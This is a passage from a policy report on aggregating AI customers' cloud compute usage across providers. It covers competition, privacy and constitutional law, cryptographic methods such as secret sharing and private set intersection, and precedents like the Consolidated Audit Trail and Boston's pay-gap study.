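A legally required report to a regulator avoids that problem. Each provider acts because the law orders it to, so there is no agreement with a rival to challenge. Similarly, in EU law, the Court of Justice held in *Ladbroke Racing* (1997) that Article 101 doesn't apply where national law leaves companies no room for independent conduct. The protection covers only what the law requires, so if A and B chose to hold a monthly meeting to "reconcile" their reports before filing them, they would be liable for it. A regulator can also recreate the problem by sending too much information back to the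 companies that report, as the DEA's tool for opioid distributors does.

A legislature could combine the last two designs by requiring providers to report to an independent body and adding an antitrust exemption limited to that purpose. In 2015, Congress passed a temporary exemption of this type for companies that exchange information about cyber threats. Without legislation, providers' lawyers would probably advise against exchanging anything recent enough to be useful. Cryptographic methods could let the intermediary do its arithmetic without seeing the individual shares, but competition authorities would still look at the result each provider receives.

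### Few customers, but the largest accounts

Supporters of an exchange can reply that it would affect very few customers. A provider may have thousands, of which perhaps 20 would ever be large enough to trigger a request. Prices for the other customers would stay private, and rivals would still have to compete for their business.

The number of customers is a poor measure here because compute is unevenly distributed among them. The invented provider whose chip-hours were checked against its capacity in the previous section sold 50 million chip-hours, and the customers large enough to report individually used 41 million of them, or 82 percent. Real providers can also depend heavily on one account. In January 2026, Microsoft said that OpenAI made up about 45 percent of its $625 billion of contracted commercial revenue still to come. Multi-cloud customers in the CMA's data were also few but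 made up two-fifths of spending.

An exchange of usage data limited to customers near the threshold would cover most of the business that AI compute providers compete for. These customers also negotiate their prices individually, so a rival provider learning what they rent matters most for them. A small company that pays the list price loses nothing if a rival learns the same about it.

The reply is stronger for schemes that set a very high threshold and share only a customer's tier. If 15 developers are far above the threshold and this is well known from the news, a rival learns almost nothing when their tier is confirmed. Anthropic's suppliers could have learned more from its prospectus. Sharing is sensitive when a developer is close to the threshold and its size isn't public, or when providers exchange amounts.

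### Costs to small providers

Small providers would bear a larger burden in proportion to their business. If 30 providers each asked all the others about 20 customers a month, every provider would receive 580 requests. At 15 minutes each, answering them would take 145 hours, close to the monthly hours of one full-time employee, which is negligible for Microsoft but significant for a start-up with 20 staff. Most replies would be "not our customer", so an automatic lookup by registration number would remove most of this work. An intermediary would remove nearly all of it, because each provider would send one monthly file instead of answering requests.

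Smaller providers would also reveal more about themselves. A request about Larkfield reveals only one of a large cloud's many accounts to its rivals. If Larkfield rents most of C's chips, the same request reveals nearly all of C's business. CoreWeave was in that position before it listed its shares in 2025. Its prospectus showed that Microsoft had provided 62 percent of its 2024 revenue. A large rival that knew when such a contract ended could offer the customer a lower price and leave the smaller firm with idle chips and the debt it took on to buy them.

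Exempting small providers would spare them this, but customers could then use those providers to keep their compute from being counted. It would be better to keep small providers in the scheme and reduce their costs, with free software for compiling the file and fees that rise with revenue. They should also have the same access to answers as the large clouds, because a small provider sees the least of a customer's use and is therefore the least likely to notice by itself that the customer belongs in a higher tier.

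## Protecting customers' usage records

To add up a customer's compute, a regulator, an intermediary or a rival provider has to hold records that the customer had shared only with its own suppliers. This raises privacy concerns because the records can include the birth dates and home addresses of a company's owners. The records can also expose business secrets, since usage shows what a company is building and how fast it is growing. A register of every large AI developer is a national security concern as well, because it would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. A safeguard against one of these risks may not reduce the others. For example, replacing names with codes hides an owner's identity, but it can't hide a company that is one of only five renting 18,000 chips.

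### What chip-hours reveal

A series of a provider's bills can reveal a lot about a project, even though the bills contain no code or training data. Suppose Larkfield AI starts a new project on chips rented by the hour, with the same peak speed and 40 percent utilization as before.

| Days | Chip-hours per day | What an analyst might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 20,000 to 60,000, lower on weekends | Staff are running experiments |
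| 31–72 | 240,000, except for three days near zero | A training run on 10,000 chips, interrupted by a fault |
| 73–90 | About 50,000 | Fine-tuning and testing |
| From 91 | 30,000, rising every week | Larkfield has released the model and is gaining users |

The analyst knows the day training began. The run used 9.4 million chip-hours over 39 active days, or about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. From this, the analyst can tell that the model has passed the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

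The analyst can also roughly estimate the model's size from the formula that links training compute to parameters and tokens. If Larkfield used 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, the model has about 335 billion parameters. If it used 100, the model has about 150 billion. The formula needs adjusting for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, and the 10,000 chips might have trained two smaller models at the same time. Chip-hours don't show what a model can do or what data it was trained on.

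How much the records reveal depends on the contract. If Larkfield had reserved 10,000 chips for the whole period, its bills would show 240,000 chip-hours every day, which would hide the pattern. Daily measurements of utilization would still reveal it. Heim and colleagues describe such measurements as "essentially metadata", but acknowledge that some metadata could expose details of a customer's data.

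Usage after a model's release is also sensitive. A company uses more compute to serve a model when it runs more copies or runs them faster, so a steady increase suggests growing sales. If the company is publicly traded, an official could learn this weeks before investors do and trade on it.

A single provider sees only part of a customer's usage over time, whereas a central register would show all of it for every large developer. A foreign intelligence service could use the register to choose which developer to steal a model from and when, since a model is most worth stealing just after its training ends. Heim and colleagues judge that the usual security measures of cloud providers and their customers are "almost certainly inadequate" against state-backed hackers. A regulator with 20 staff is unlikely to protect the register any better without help.

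### Disclosure to agencies and to private parties

The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what companies may disclose about their customers if they store or process data for the public. A cloud company that rents chips to anyone who applies probably falls under it. A firm that leases a whole site to one developer might not, because it may not be serving the public.

The Act distinguishes the contents of communications and stored files from records about the customer, such as names, payment details and, most likely, chip-hours. A provider may give these customer records to anyone except a governmental entity, meaning a US federal, state or local agency. Provider A could therefore send Larkfield's chip-hours to provider B without violating the Act, but would violate it by volunteering the same figures to BIS. Congress wanted to limit government surveillance, and left dealings between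 companies mostly to contracts and other laws.

An agency can still compel disclosure. A subpoena gets it basic facts such as the customer's name, how long the customer has used the service, which types of service they use and how they pay. For more detailed records, the agency generally needs a warrant or a court order. To get the order, it must offer specific facts showing that the records are relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. These procedures don't suit monthly reports on customers whom nobody suspects of a crime.

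| Route | Effect of the Act | What the scheme needs |
|---|---|---|
| The customer declares its total | None, because the customer discloses its own information | Nothing further under this Act |
| Providers report to a regulator | Bars voluntary reports | A statute that requires reports despite the Act, or the customer's consent |
| Providers exchange records | Allows it for records, but not for contents | Limits from another source, such as contracts and competition law |
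| A private intermediary adds up the shares | Allows providers to send it records | A ban on passing them to an agency without legal process |

A regulation alone may not be enough to authorize central aggregation, because an agency can't override a statute. Providers must report any child sexual abuse material they find to a national clearinghouse, and Congress wrote an exception into the Act to permit those reports. A similar exception for compute would be safer than relying on consent in the fine print of a cloud contract, because a customer could argue it had no real chance to refuse.

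The ban on passing records to agencies matters because the Act restricts the provider that serves the customer, but may not restrict a private company that later receives the records. US agencies have used a similar gap to buy personal data from commercial brokers. If an intermediary could sell or voluntarily give its records to the government, customers would lose the protection they had when each provider kept its own records.

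### Constitutional limits on demands for records

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and a demand for business records can count as a search. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld rules that made banks keep customer records and report large domestic cash transactions. The reports covered a limited type of transaction that Congress had reason to connect with crime, and the banks were parties to the transactions they reported. A compute provider is also a party to the rental it would report. But two justices whose votes were necessary to the majority warned that a much broader reporting duty could intrude too far on privacy.

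A Los Angeles ordinance let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand and arrest on the spot any owner who refused. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection provision because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. No one disputed the duty to keep the registers. A regulator auditing provider A should therefore issue a written demand that A can challenge before complying, and the regulator should go to a judge if it fears that A will destroy evidence.

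Routine reports fall between these cases. In 2019, a federal court in New York applied *Patel* to a city law that made home-rental platforms such as Airbnb submit data on their hosts every month. The judge temporarily blocked the law because it demanded so much data about so many people, with so little tailoring, that it probably violated the platforms' rights. The city later accepted a narrower version. A compute scheme that covers only a few hundred large corporate customers would be closer to the reporting in *Shultz*, while one that covers every cloud account would be open to the same challenge as New York's law.

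These cases protect the business that holds the records. The customer has a weaker claim, since the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that a bank's customer has no Fourth Amendment right in the bank's own records. The Court made an exception for a phone's location history in 2018, but called that decision narrow. Larkfield would mostly have to rely on whatever protection the statute gives it.

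### When EU data protection law applies

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about living people. Heim and colleagues see this as a point in favor of limiting oversight to frontier AI, because the customers are companies and the GDPR usually places fewer constraints on company data. For example, a record that Larkfield AI Ltd used 5.8 million chip-hours is not in itself personal data.

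A usable report usually includes some personal data. The name of the officer who signed a declaration, an engineer's work email address, a login IP address and a beneficial owner's details can all identify a person. Records about a customer who trades under their own name can be personal data too. A provider subject to the GDPR needs a legal basis for sharing any of this data, must share no more than the purpose requires and normally has to tell the people concerned.

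Under the GDPR, a legal duty to report can be a basis for sharing personal data, but only if the duty comes from EU law or the law of a member state. Suppose provider B is in Germany and an American rule requires it to report to BIS. B could not treat that rule as a legal obligation under the GDPR. It would have to show a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people in the record, and would also need grounds for sending their data to the United States.

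Leaving personal details out of the monthly report solves most of the privacy problem. The file can contain only a registration number and chip-hours, and the regulator can ask for an owner's details in the rare case where it can't match two records.

### Reports that cross borders

Removing personal data doesn't end the conflict, because governments also object to foreign access to company data. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to guard against foreign government access to non-personal data held in the EU when that access would break EU or national law. It is debatable whether this covers a provider's own usage logs or only the data customers store, and a European provider would want an answer before reporting to BIS.

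The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from US providers even when it is stored abroad. Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence work if directed to. Heim and colleagues expect that fear of government access could make customers avoid providers in countries with an oversight scheme. They also note that the EU's highest court has twice overturned arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. The current arrangement has also been challenged in court.

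They suggest that providers report to the allied government where the customer is based, which would then share some information with the United States. If a German customer used an American cloud, the German government would receive the report and might pass on only the customer's total or tier. This keeps detailed records under the law of the customer's own country, but it makes the total depend on how quickly and willingly the two governments cooperate. No such agreement for compute exists yet.

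### Public records requests

Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone, including a competitor or a journalist, can ask a federal agency for its records, but the agency may withhold confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court broadened that exemption in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), in which a newspaper had asked for the amount each store received in food stamp payments. The court held that such figures are confidential at least when their owner keeps them private and gives them to the government under an assurance of privacy. Larkfield's chip-hours are similar because they also show how much business a company does.

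Two weaknesses remain. Agencies usually warn the company that submitted a record before releasing it. Here that company is the cloud provider, so the customer, which has the most to lose, might not hear that someone has requested the record. A customer that announces its cloud contracts in press releases may also find it harder to argue that it keeps its usage private.

A compute law could avoid both problems by exempting the reports from public disclosure outright, as the export control statute already does for license applications and some other submissions. The regulator could still publish how many customers are in the higher tier and how many reports it corrected, so that outsiders could judge the scheme. It should not publish a tier's total chip-hours if the tier has only two or three members, because each member could subtract its own figure and learn about the others' usage.

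### Objections to identifying cloud customers

Much of the opposition to customer checks in the cloud concerns the US proposal of January 2024, which would have made providers verify every foreign customer, however small. In a 2023 report cited by Heim and colleagues, a presidential advisory committee of telecommunications and technology executives doubted that the measure would stop cyberattacks, since attackers can use false identities, and warned that it could harm privacy and American providers' sales abroad. Privacy advocates say identity checks are a particular problem for people with good reason to rent a server anonymously, such as dissidents. The passport records that providers collect from these customers could also be stolen.

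Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, report that customer identification in the cloud has been "deemed incompatible" with privacy rules, citing a 2024 publication by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells cloud services, though they favor exploring cloud oversight. They add that nobody has yet investigated its legal, commercial and technical feasibility in depth. "Incompatible" seems too strong for a scheme limited to large companies, because the GDPR covers little of their data.

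In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim also predicted an industry backlash against any requirement that significantly affected privacy. They recalled Apple's refusal in 2016 to help the FBI unlock an iPhone, and noted that some providers advertise services designed so that the provider can't see a customer's data.

Heim and colleagues reply that their proposal is much narrower than the 2024 rule. It would cover only customers using enough compute for frontier AI, nearly all of them large corporations. This is a good answer to the worry about dissidents and small businesses as long as the threshold stays high. If governments lower it as training becomes more efficient, the scheme will reach smaller companies.

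They also limit the data to what providers already collect for billing and maintenance, without access to code or training data. This protects the contents of a customer's work but does less to protect business secrets. Larkfield's bills alone revealed when its training run started and roughly how large it was, so records a provider already holds can still harm a customer if others get them.

Finally, Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could report to the government only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would keep most customers' records out of government hands, but the regulator couldn't use these reports to add up a customer's compute across providers. When Larkfield divides its work among A, B and C, none of them has grounds for suspicion, so none would report. A regulator that totals usage centrally has to give up this protection for customers above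 the reporting floor, and in return should face stricter limits on what data it collects and how it uses them.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The Consolidated Audit Trail is a central record of orders and trades in US stocks and options that lets regulators follow one customer's orders across brokers and exchanges. Previously, the SEC had to piece together trading activity from many sources, some of which had no common fields for linking their records. *Government in the Dark*, by SIFMA, a trade association for brokers and banks, traces the project to the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The SEC ordered the exchanges to build the system in 2012, approved their plan in 2016 and was told in July 2024 that it was complete.

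The Consolidated Audit Trail has cost far more than expected. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the agency estimated in 2016 that the system would cost about $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. The plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, and the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. The budget has since fallen to about $156 million for 2026. A compute register would not have this problem with volume, because 30 providers each reporting 20 customers a month would produce only 7,200 records a year. Most of its cost would go to staff and security.

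The dispute over personal data is more relevant. The original plan was to collect names, addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers so that regulators could quickly identify whoever was behind a suspicious trade. Markets Media's *SEC Removes Personally Identifiable Information from CAT* reported SIFMA's complaint that the database was "a ripe target for cyber criminals". A civil liberties group sued in 2024, arguing that the system was an unconstitutional search of ordinary investors.

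The SEC made concessions in stages. In 2020, it let the exchanges stop collecting Social Security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025, it stopped requiring the names, addresses and birth years of most individual American investors. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) extended this to foreign investors and companies in January 2026, removed employers' tax numbers and required the operator to delete the details already stored.

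The system can still link one customer's trades at different brokers. Each broker converts the customer's Social Security or tax number into a coded value and sends that value instead of the number, separately from the customer's other data. A separate part of the system converts the value again into a final identifier, which the broker never sees. Since every broker starts from the same number and follows the same steps, the customer gets the same identifier everywhere. If regulators need a name, they ask a broker that reported the account.

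A compute register could copy this by using a secret key to convert each company's registration number into a code. If the conversion used no key, a thief could run every number on a public list of companies through the same formula and see which codes matched. Even with a key, the codes would conceal large developers less well than they conceal small investors, because anyone who knew from the news that Larkfield had rented 18,000 chips could look for a customer of that size.

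Removing personal data saved an estimated $12 million a year, but regulators have to keep using older systems to find out who made a trade, and must wait for brokers to answer. When some in the industry asked whether the coded identifiers were still needed, a group of exchanges replied that removing them would raise costs, because brokers would have to answer more requests for information. The coded identifiers, which link records, proved more useful than the personal details attached to them, so a compute scheme has good reason to start without those details.

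Who should run and pay for the system is also in dispute. In July 2025, a federal appeals court threw out the arrangement for charging its costs to exchanges and brokers. The exchanges then proposed further cuts, which Katten's *A Leaner CAT for 2026* put at $55 million to $73 million a year. The SEC approved them in March 2026, according to Deloitte's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan Related to Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the system from the 29 exchanges and associations that run it and have Congress fund it. Comments are open until January 25, 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The plan is meant to save more than $100 million a year, according to Randall's *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (2026).

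The American Securities Association, an industry group that had called the database a "honeypot", welcomed the proposal. This is a little surprising, since government control doesn't make data safe. Four months earlier, the association had cited an inspector general's inquiry into leaked SEC case files as proof of the risk in holding personal data (Randall, 2026, *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*). Deleting personal details presumably made the change of control easier to accept.

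SIFMA also complains that the SEC used data collected for market surveillance to justify major new rules. Companies couldn't examine the data, so they had trouble disputing the agency's conclusions. A compute regulator would be similarly tempted, because its register would be the best available evidence on where to set the threshold. It could reasonably use the register for that if it published enough combined figures for others to check its reasoning.

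### A minimum set of safeguards

The first safeguard is to collect less data. If a rule counts compute over 13 weeks instead of 90 days, the regulator can collect weekly totals instead of the daily figures it would need to calculate every possible 90-day period. Weekly totals show the start of a training run less precisely. The regulator also needs only one average utilization figure per report to convert chip-hours to FLOP, so it doesn't need daily readings that show when a run failed or ended.

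| Safeguard | Minimum rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fields collected | Registration number, chip model, weekly chip-hours, average utilization, contract dates and resale. Owners' details only on request, to resolve a doubtful match. | A thief can't steal what the regulator never received, and most matches don't need personal data. |
| Retention | The regulator deletes usage figures after one year, unless a case is open, and keeps only its decisions on tiers. Providers and customers keep the originals for five years. | Old figures still show how a company grew, while auditors can get the originals when they need them. |
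| Access logs | The system records who looked up which customer, when and why. Someone outside the unit reviews the log every month. | Staff could sell the data or trade shares on it. With a few hundred customers, a reviewer can notice an unexplained search. |
| Purpose limits | The regulator uses the records to assign tiers, enforce the reporting rule and review the threshold. Other agencies need legal process. The law exempts the records from public requests. | Customers agreed to none of this, and are more likely to report honestly if the figures can't resurface in a tax case or a rival's hands. |
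| Breach duties | The regulator tells affected customers and providers within 72 hours of discovering a leak. | Most breach laws cover only personal data, so a leak of a company's chip-hours might otherwise stay secret while the company could still tighten its security. |
| Correction | Customers can see their own records and the companies grouped with them. The regulator sends any correction to every provider that received the wrong tier. | A wrong link can put a company under checks meant for another, and correcting only the register would leave the providers acting on the mistake. |

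Retention needs the most care, because deleting records can also help a customer that lied. If Larkfield hid provider B's share and the regulator deleted its own figures after a year, an auditor in the third year would have to rebuild the total from the files of A, B and C. This would be slower, but possible if the regulator keeps a list of which providers reported Larkfield's usage and any provider going out of business must hand its records to a custodian.

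## Computing a total without revealing the shares

Access logs and retention limits protect usage records after they are collected. Secure multiparty computation can remove the need to collect them in one place. These cryptographic methods let several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Providers A, B and C could use them to find out that Larkfield AI is over the threshold without revealing to each other or the regulator how much compute each one supplied.

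The *UN Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023) distinguishes the goal of input privacy, which means that nobody sees the figures that go into a calculation, from that of output privacy, which means that nobody can work them out from the result. Secure multiparty computation provides input privacy. Output privacy depends on what the providers ask to have calculated, and it is harder to achieve when a customer has only a few providers.

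### Splitting a figure into random pieces

The simplest method is additive secret sharing. In units of 10²⁴ FLOP, A supplied 16.6, B 12.4 and C 8.3, calculated from their bills as before, and the threshold is 25. The providers agree to count in a circle that returns to zero at 100, as a clock does at 12, so that 216.6 counts as 16.6. Then they take four steps:

1. Each provider splits its figure into three pieces. It picks two of them at random between 0 and 99.9, and chooses the last so that all three add up to its figure.
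2. It keeps one piece and sends one to each of the other providers.
3. Each provider adds up the three pieces it now holds.
4. The providers announce these sums and add them together.

| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | Sum of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's 16.6 | 71.3 | 58.9 | 86.4 | 216.6, counts as 16.6 |
| B's 12.4 | 31.6 | 93.5 | 87.3 | 212.4, counts as 12.4 |
| C's 8.3 | 25.8 | 7.1 | 75.4 | 108.3, counts as 8.3 |
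| Announced sum | 28.7 | 59.5 | 49.1 | 137.3, counts as 37.3 |

The result is the true total, 37.3, because adding the nine pieces by column gives the same answer as adding them by row.

B learns nothing about A's share from the 58.9 it received, because for any share A might have, some value of the missing piece would bring the sum to that share. This requires counting in a circle. If A instead split 16.6 into ordinary positive numbers and B received a piece of 15, B would know that A's share was at least 15. The circle must also be larger than any possible total. On a circle of 100, a customer with a total of 120 would appear to have 20.

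With 30 providers, it would be simpler for each to send its pieces to three independent organizations, called hosts, which do the arithmetic for everyone. A hacker who broke into one host would find only random numbers.

### Comparing the total with the threshold

Announcing the sums reveals the exact total, but a provider needs only a yes-or-no answer, which secure comparison supplies. *Privacy-Preserving Analytics for Smart Meter (AMI) Data* (2025) traces the field to a puzzle posed by the computer scientist Andrew Yao, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without disclosing their wealth. Yao's solution worked for two parties, and researchers later extended it to any number of parties.

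In one such method, the providers keep the sums 28.7, 59.5 and 49.1 private and use them as inputs to a second calculation. Each provider writes its sum in binary and splits every digit into three random bits, one for each provider. The three bits stand for 1 if an odd number of them are 1s, and for 0 otherwise. To add two hidden digits, each provider adds its own bits and sends nothing. To multiply them, the providers exchange messages masked with fresh random bits. Any calculation on binary digits can be built from these additions and multiplications, so the providers can add the three sums, remove the hundreds and compare the result with 25 without seeing any intermediate number.

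The comparison depends on the first digit from the left where the two numbers differ. In tenths, Larkfield's total is 373, or 101110101 in binary, and the threshold is 250, or 011111010. They differ in the first digit, where the total has a 1, so the total is larger. The providers reveal their bits only for the answer, a single digit that is 1 for yes.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) warned that secure computation could slow a calculation by several orders of magnitude, and recommended it mainly for simple calculations or cases where privacy is especially valuable. Adding three numbers and comparing the total with a fourth is very simple, so speed should not be an obstacle, even with 600 records a month.

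### Finding shared customers

The example so far assumes that A, B and C know they all supply Larkfield. In practice, A may not know whether Larkfield has other suppliers, and won't want to show rivals its customer list to find out.

Exchanging hashes of the names would not reliably hide them. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length code that is always the same for the same text and is practically impossible to reverse. But B could hash every name in a public company register and look for the results in A's list, as a thief could with a regulator's unkeyed codes. A secret key wouldn't prevent this, because every provider would need it to produce matching codes, and B could use it to test names in the same way. Hashing also makes matching harder, because "Larkfield AI Ltd" and "Larkfield A.I. Limited" produce completely different codes.

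Private set intersection solves this by giving each provider its own key. Suppose Larkfield's registration number has the code 5. To lock a code, a provider raises it to a secret power, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. A's secret power is 3 and B's is 7, though real systems can use numbers hundreds of digits long.

- A locks 5 and gets 10, since 5³ is 125, which leaves a remainder of 10. It sends 10 to B, which locks it again and gets 14.
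- B locks its own copy of 5 and gets 17. It sends 17 to A, which locks it again and also gets 14.

The results match because the order of the locks doesn't matter, and the match shows that the customer is on both lists. If a customer is only on A's list, B sees a locked code that matches nothing, and B can't test guesses against that code without A's key.

B could still cheat by adding every known AI developer to its own list. Each match would then reveal one of A's customers. To prevent this, the regulator could give each registered customer a signed token to pass to its providers, and B could list only customers that had given it a token.

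Matching customers is harder with more providers, because a customer may use only some of them. *Delegated multi-party private set intersections from extendable output functions* describes how to find items that appear on every party's list, such as a date when everyone is free. That would find Larkfield, which uses all three providers, but not a customer that uses only A and B. Thirty providers could compare their lists in pairs, which takes 435 comparisons, but A would then learn which rivals supply Larkfield. It is better to keep the matches hidden too and feed the matched records straight into the addition.

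### What the answer gives away

However good the cryptography is, each provider can combine the answer with its own figure, just as it could with a customer's declaration.

| Answer | A, with 16.6, learns that the others supply | B, with 12.4 | C, with 8.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total is 37.3 | 20.7 | 24.9 | 29.0 |
| The total is over 25 | At least 8.4 | At least 12.6 | At least 16.7 |

With only two providers, cryptography can't hide the shares if both see an exact total, because each can subtract its own share to get the other's. Even with three providers, A, B and C, A can work out B's share if it has read the size of C's contract in a press release or if C tells A its figure.

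A yes-or-no answer is much safer, provided that A can't keep asking. Suppose A can choose the threshold and has learned that the total is over 25 and under 50. It then asks whether the total is over 37.5, 31.3, 34.4, 35.9 and 36.7, halving the remaining range each time. After five questions, A knows that the total is between 36.7 and 37.5, so B and C together supply between 20.1 and 20.9.

Fixing the threshold at 25 doesn't stop this, because A can change its own input instead. The answer is yes if A enters 5 and no if it enters 4, so A learns that B and C together supply between 20 and 21.

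The rules for running queries therefore need as much care as the protocol. The providers should run one calculation per customer per month, on a fixed date, with a threshold that none of them can change. Each should commit to its figure beforehand so that it can't try one figure and then another. Sending the result only to the regulator is safer still. The regulator would then tell the providers the customer's due diligence tier, and they could not run queries themselves. Unlike in ordinary central aggregation, the regulator would never hold the individual shares.

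Some common protections for statistics don't suit this task. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025) describes infrastructure for trading data that releases a combined result only if enough participants contribute. Under such a rule, a customer could avoid the higher tier by using only two providers. Adding random noise to the total would hide the shares better, but it could also misclassify a customer whose total is near the threshold.

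### Trusted intermediaries and protected hardware

The providers could avoid most of this mathematics by using an independent intermediary of the kind described earlier, such as an accounting firm. The intermediary can ask about a figure that looks wrong and call a customer about a doubtful match. But it sees every provider's figures, so a single hacker or dishonest employee could expose them all, and a court could order the intermediary to hand them over.

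Protected hardware shifts that trust from the intermediary's staff to a chip. Some processors can set aside a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's administrator isn't supposed to be able to read. The chip signs a statement showing exactly which program is running there. Each provider checks the statement, then encrypts its report so that only that program can open it. The program adds up the shares, releases the tier and deletes the rest. The advertising company Criteo describes a similar proposal for measuring online ads, in which a sealed program decrypts reports from browsers and releases only totals with noise added.

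A service for banks resembles the compute problem more closely. Some borrowers use the same document to get loans from several lenders, none of which can see the others' records. The company MonetaGo checks lending documents from many institutions and flags duplicates. According to AMD, which makes the processors, the service relies on protected hardware in Google's cloud.

Running the calculation on a participating provider's cloud would be awkward, because the host would also be submitting figures. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists protected-hardware products from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and all three would be in that position. The hardware's protection is meant to keep out the machine's owner, but *DICOMPUTE* (2026) cautions that it does so only under specific assumptions. One danger is that an attacker can infer what a chip is processing from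 a side channel, such as its power use. Whoever owns the building can measure that most easily, so the machine should be in a neutral data center.

| | Trusted intermediary | Protected hardware | Secure multiparty computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What providers must trust | The intermediary's staff and security | The chip maker, and whoever reviewed the program | That the hosts won't collude, and whoever reviewed the program |
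| Cost | Lowest: a small staff and ordinary software | Moderate: close to normal speed, but needs expert setup and review | Highest: several independent hosts, specialist programming and slower calculation |
| How it can fail | One breach exposes every figure | A flaw in the chip exposes every figure, perhaps without anyone noticing | Colluding hosts can expose every figure; one that stops can halt the calculation |

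Designers of secure multiparty computation can choose which failure to guard against most. *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (2025) considers systems that stay secure even if most of the hosts are dishonest, and notes that their calculations may never finish. When adding up compute, missing one month's total is less harmful than leaking the providers' individual figures, as long as the regulator can run the calculation again or use an ordinary report instead.

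### Boston's pay records

Employers in Greater Boston have used secure multiparty computation for about ten years to measure the pay gap between women and men without disclosing their payrolls. In 2014, the city asked for a way to do this, and Boston University ran the first pilot in 2015 and 2016, according to the university's *From Data to Policy* (2025).

The design resembles secret sharing with two hosts. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts* explains that each employer adds a huge random number to each of its pay totals. The employer sends the masked totals to the university and the random numbers to an independent third party, which gives the university only their sum. For compute, provider A might mask 16.6 as 541.5, B might mask 12.4 as 323.1, and C might mask 8.3 as 710.5. The masked figures add up to 1,575.1 and the random numbers to 1,537.8, so the true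 total is the difference, 37.3. The university and the third party could recover each provider's figure only by combining the data they hold.

Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reports that the 2025 round covered 125,000 employees at 101 organizations and found that women earned 88 cents for every dollar men earned. Participation was voluntary, and those organizations employed only about 11 percent of the area's workers. Missing participants matter more for a compute total, which needs every provider, than for an average. A 2024 Massachusetts law requires employers with at least 100 employees to submit wage data, and the state chose the university's platform for the combined reports.

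### Estonia's tax and education records

An Estonian project from 2015 is a better test of linking records. Universities suspected that computing students were dropping out because companies hired them too early. To check this, researchers had to link the education ministry's records with tax records, which are secret by law. *Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes how they linked 623,361 education records with 10,495,760 tax records.

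The education ministry and the tax authority split each value into three random pieces and sent one to each of three hosts: the state's information systems authority, the finance ministry's computing center, and Cybernetica, the company that developed the software. To link the records, the hosts shuffled the rows, jointly encrypted the ID numbers and compared only the encrypted versions, which matched when two records belonged to the same person. The hosts could see how many records each group contained, but not whose they were. A compute scheme could link records the same way, using registration numbers.

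The method was also more accurate than ordinary anonymization. In a parallel study, the statisticians used data from which officials had removed people with rare combinations of characteristics, which shrank the sample by 10 to 30 percent. The full data showed that computing students in bachelor's programs worked no more than other students.

Preparing the data took almost 385 hours of computing. A larger set of test data had taken only 60 hours in the laboratory, where the hosts' machines communicated over a local network instead of the internet. When the analyst's connection dropped during a calculation, the servers stopped accepting new ones. The hosts had to restart the servers about 25 times, and a restart could take a whole working day because it involved three organizations. A compute scheme would have far fewer records, but it could run into the same practical problems.

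The software treated some missing income figures as unknown instead of zero, so most students appeared to have no income. Rerunning the calculation took about six days, and the analyst then lost more than eight days by mistakenly using the old version. Another error mixed up the codes for whether students had graduated. The graphs still looked plausible, so the team noticed the error too late to redo them all.

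Analysts usually catch reporting mistakes by looking at the data, which nobody could do here. If a compute provider reported its chip-hours in thousands by mistake, the only sign might be that a customer seemed to be under the threshold. Each provider's software should therefore check the provider's figures before splitting them, for example by comparing them with last month's bills.

### Project Aurora's artificial payments

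*Project Aurora* (2023), by the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, tested whether pooling data protected by privacy technology could help banks find more of the money laundering that spans several of them. The test used artificial payments among more than 155,000 accounts at 29 financial institutions in six countries, according to the Bank's *Project Aurora Phase 2*.

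The project protected account details with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data, and added random noise to payment data before pooling them. Some tests used federated learning, in which institutions or countries trained a shared detection model on their own data and exchanged only the changes to the model. The project didn't use secret sharing.

The software found about 75 percent of the launderers when all countries' data was in one pool. With separate national pools, it found about 60 percent, or 70 percent if the countries also trained a model together. The Bank reports up to three times as many detections as banks achieved alone, and up to 80 percent fewer false alarms. But this comparison overstates the benefit of pooling, because the banks working alone used fixed rules while the pooled data was analyzed with machine learning.

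Artificial data also can't show whether real banks would supply complete records or the law would let them. In July 2025, the Bank invited organizations to submit real-world cases for a second phase, according to its project page. The results are encouraging for finding patterns, where a little noise does no harm, but less informative about adding up exact figures near a threshold.

### Research on AI compute

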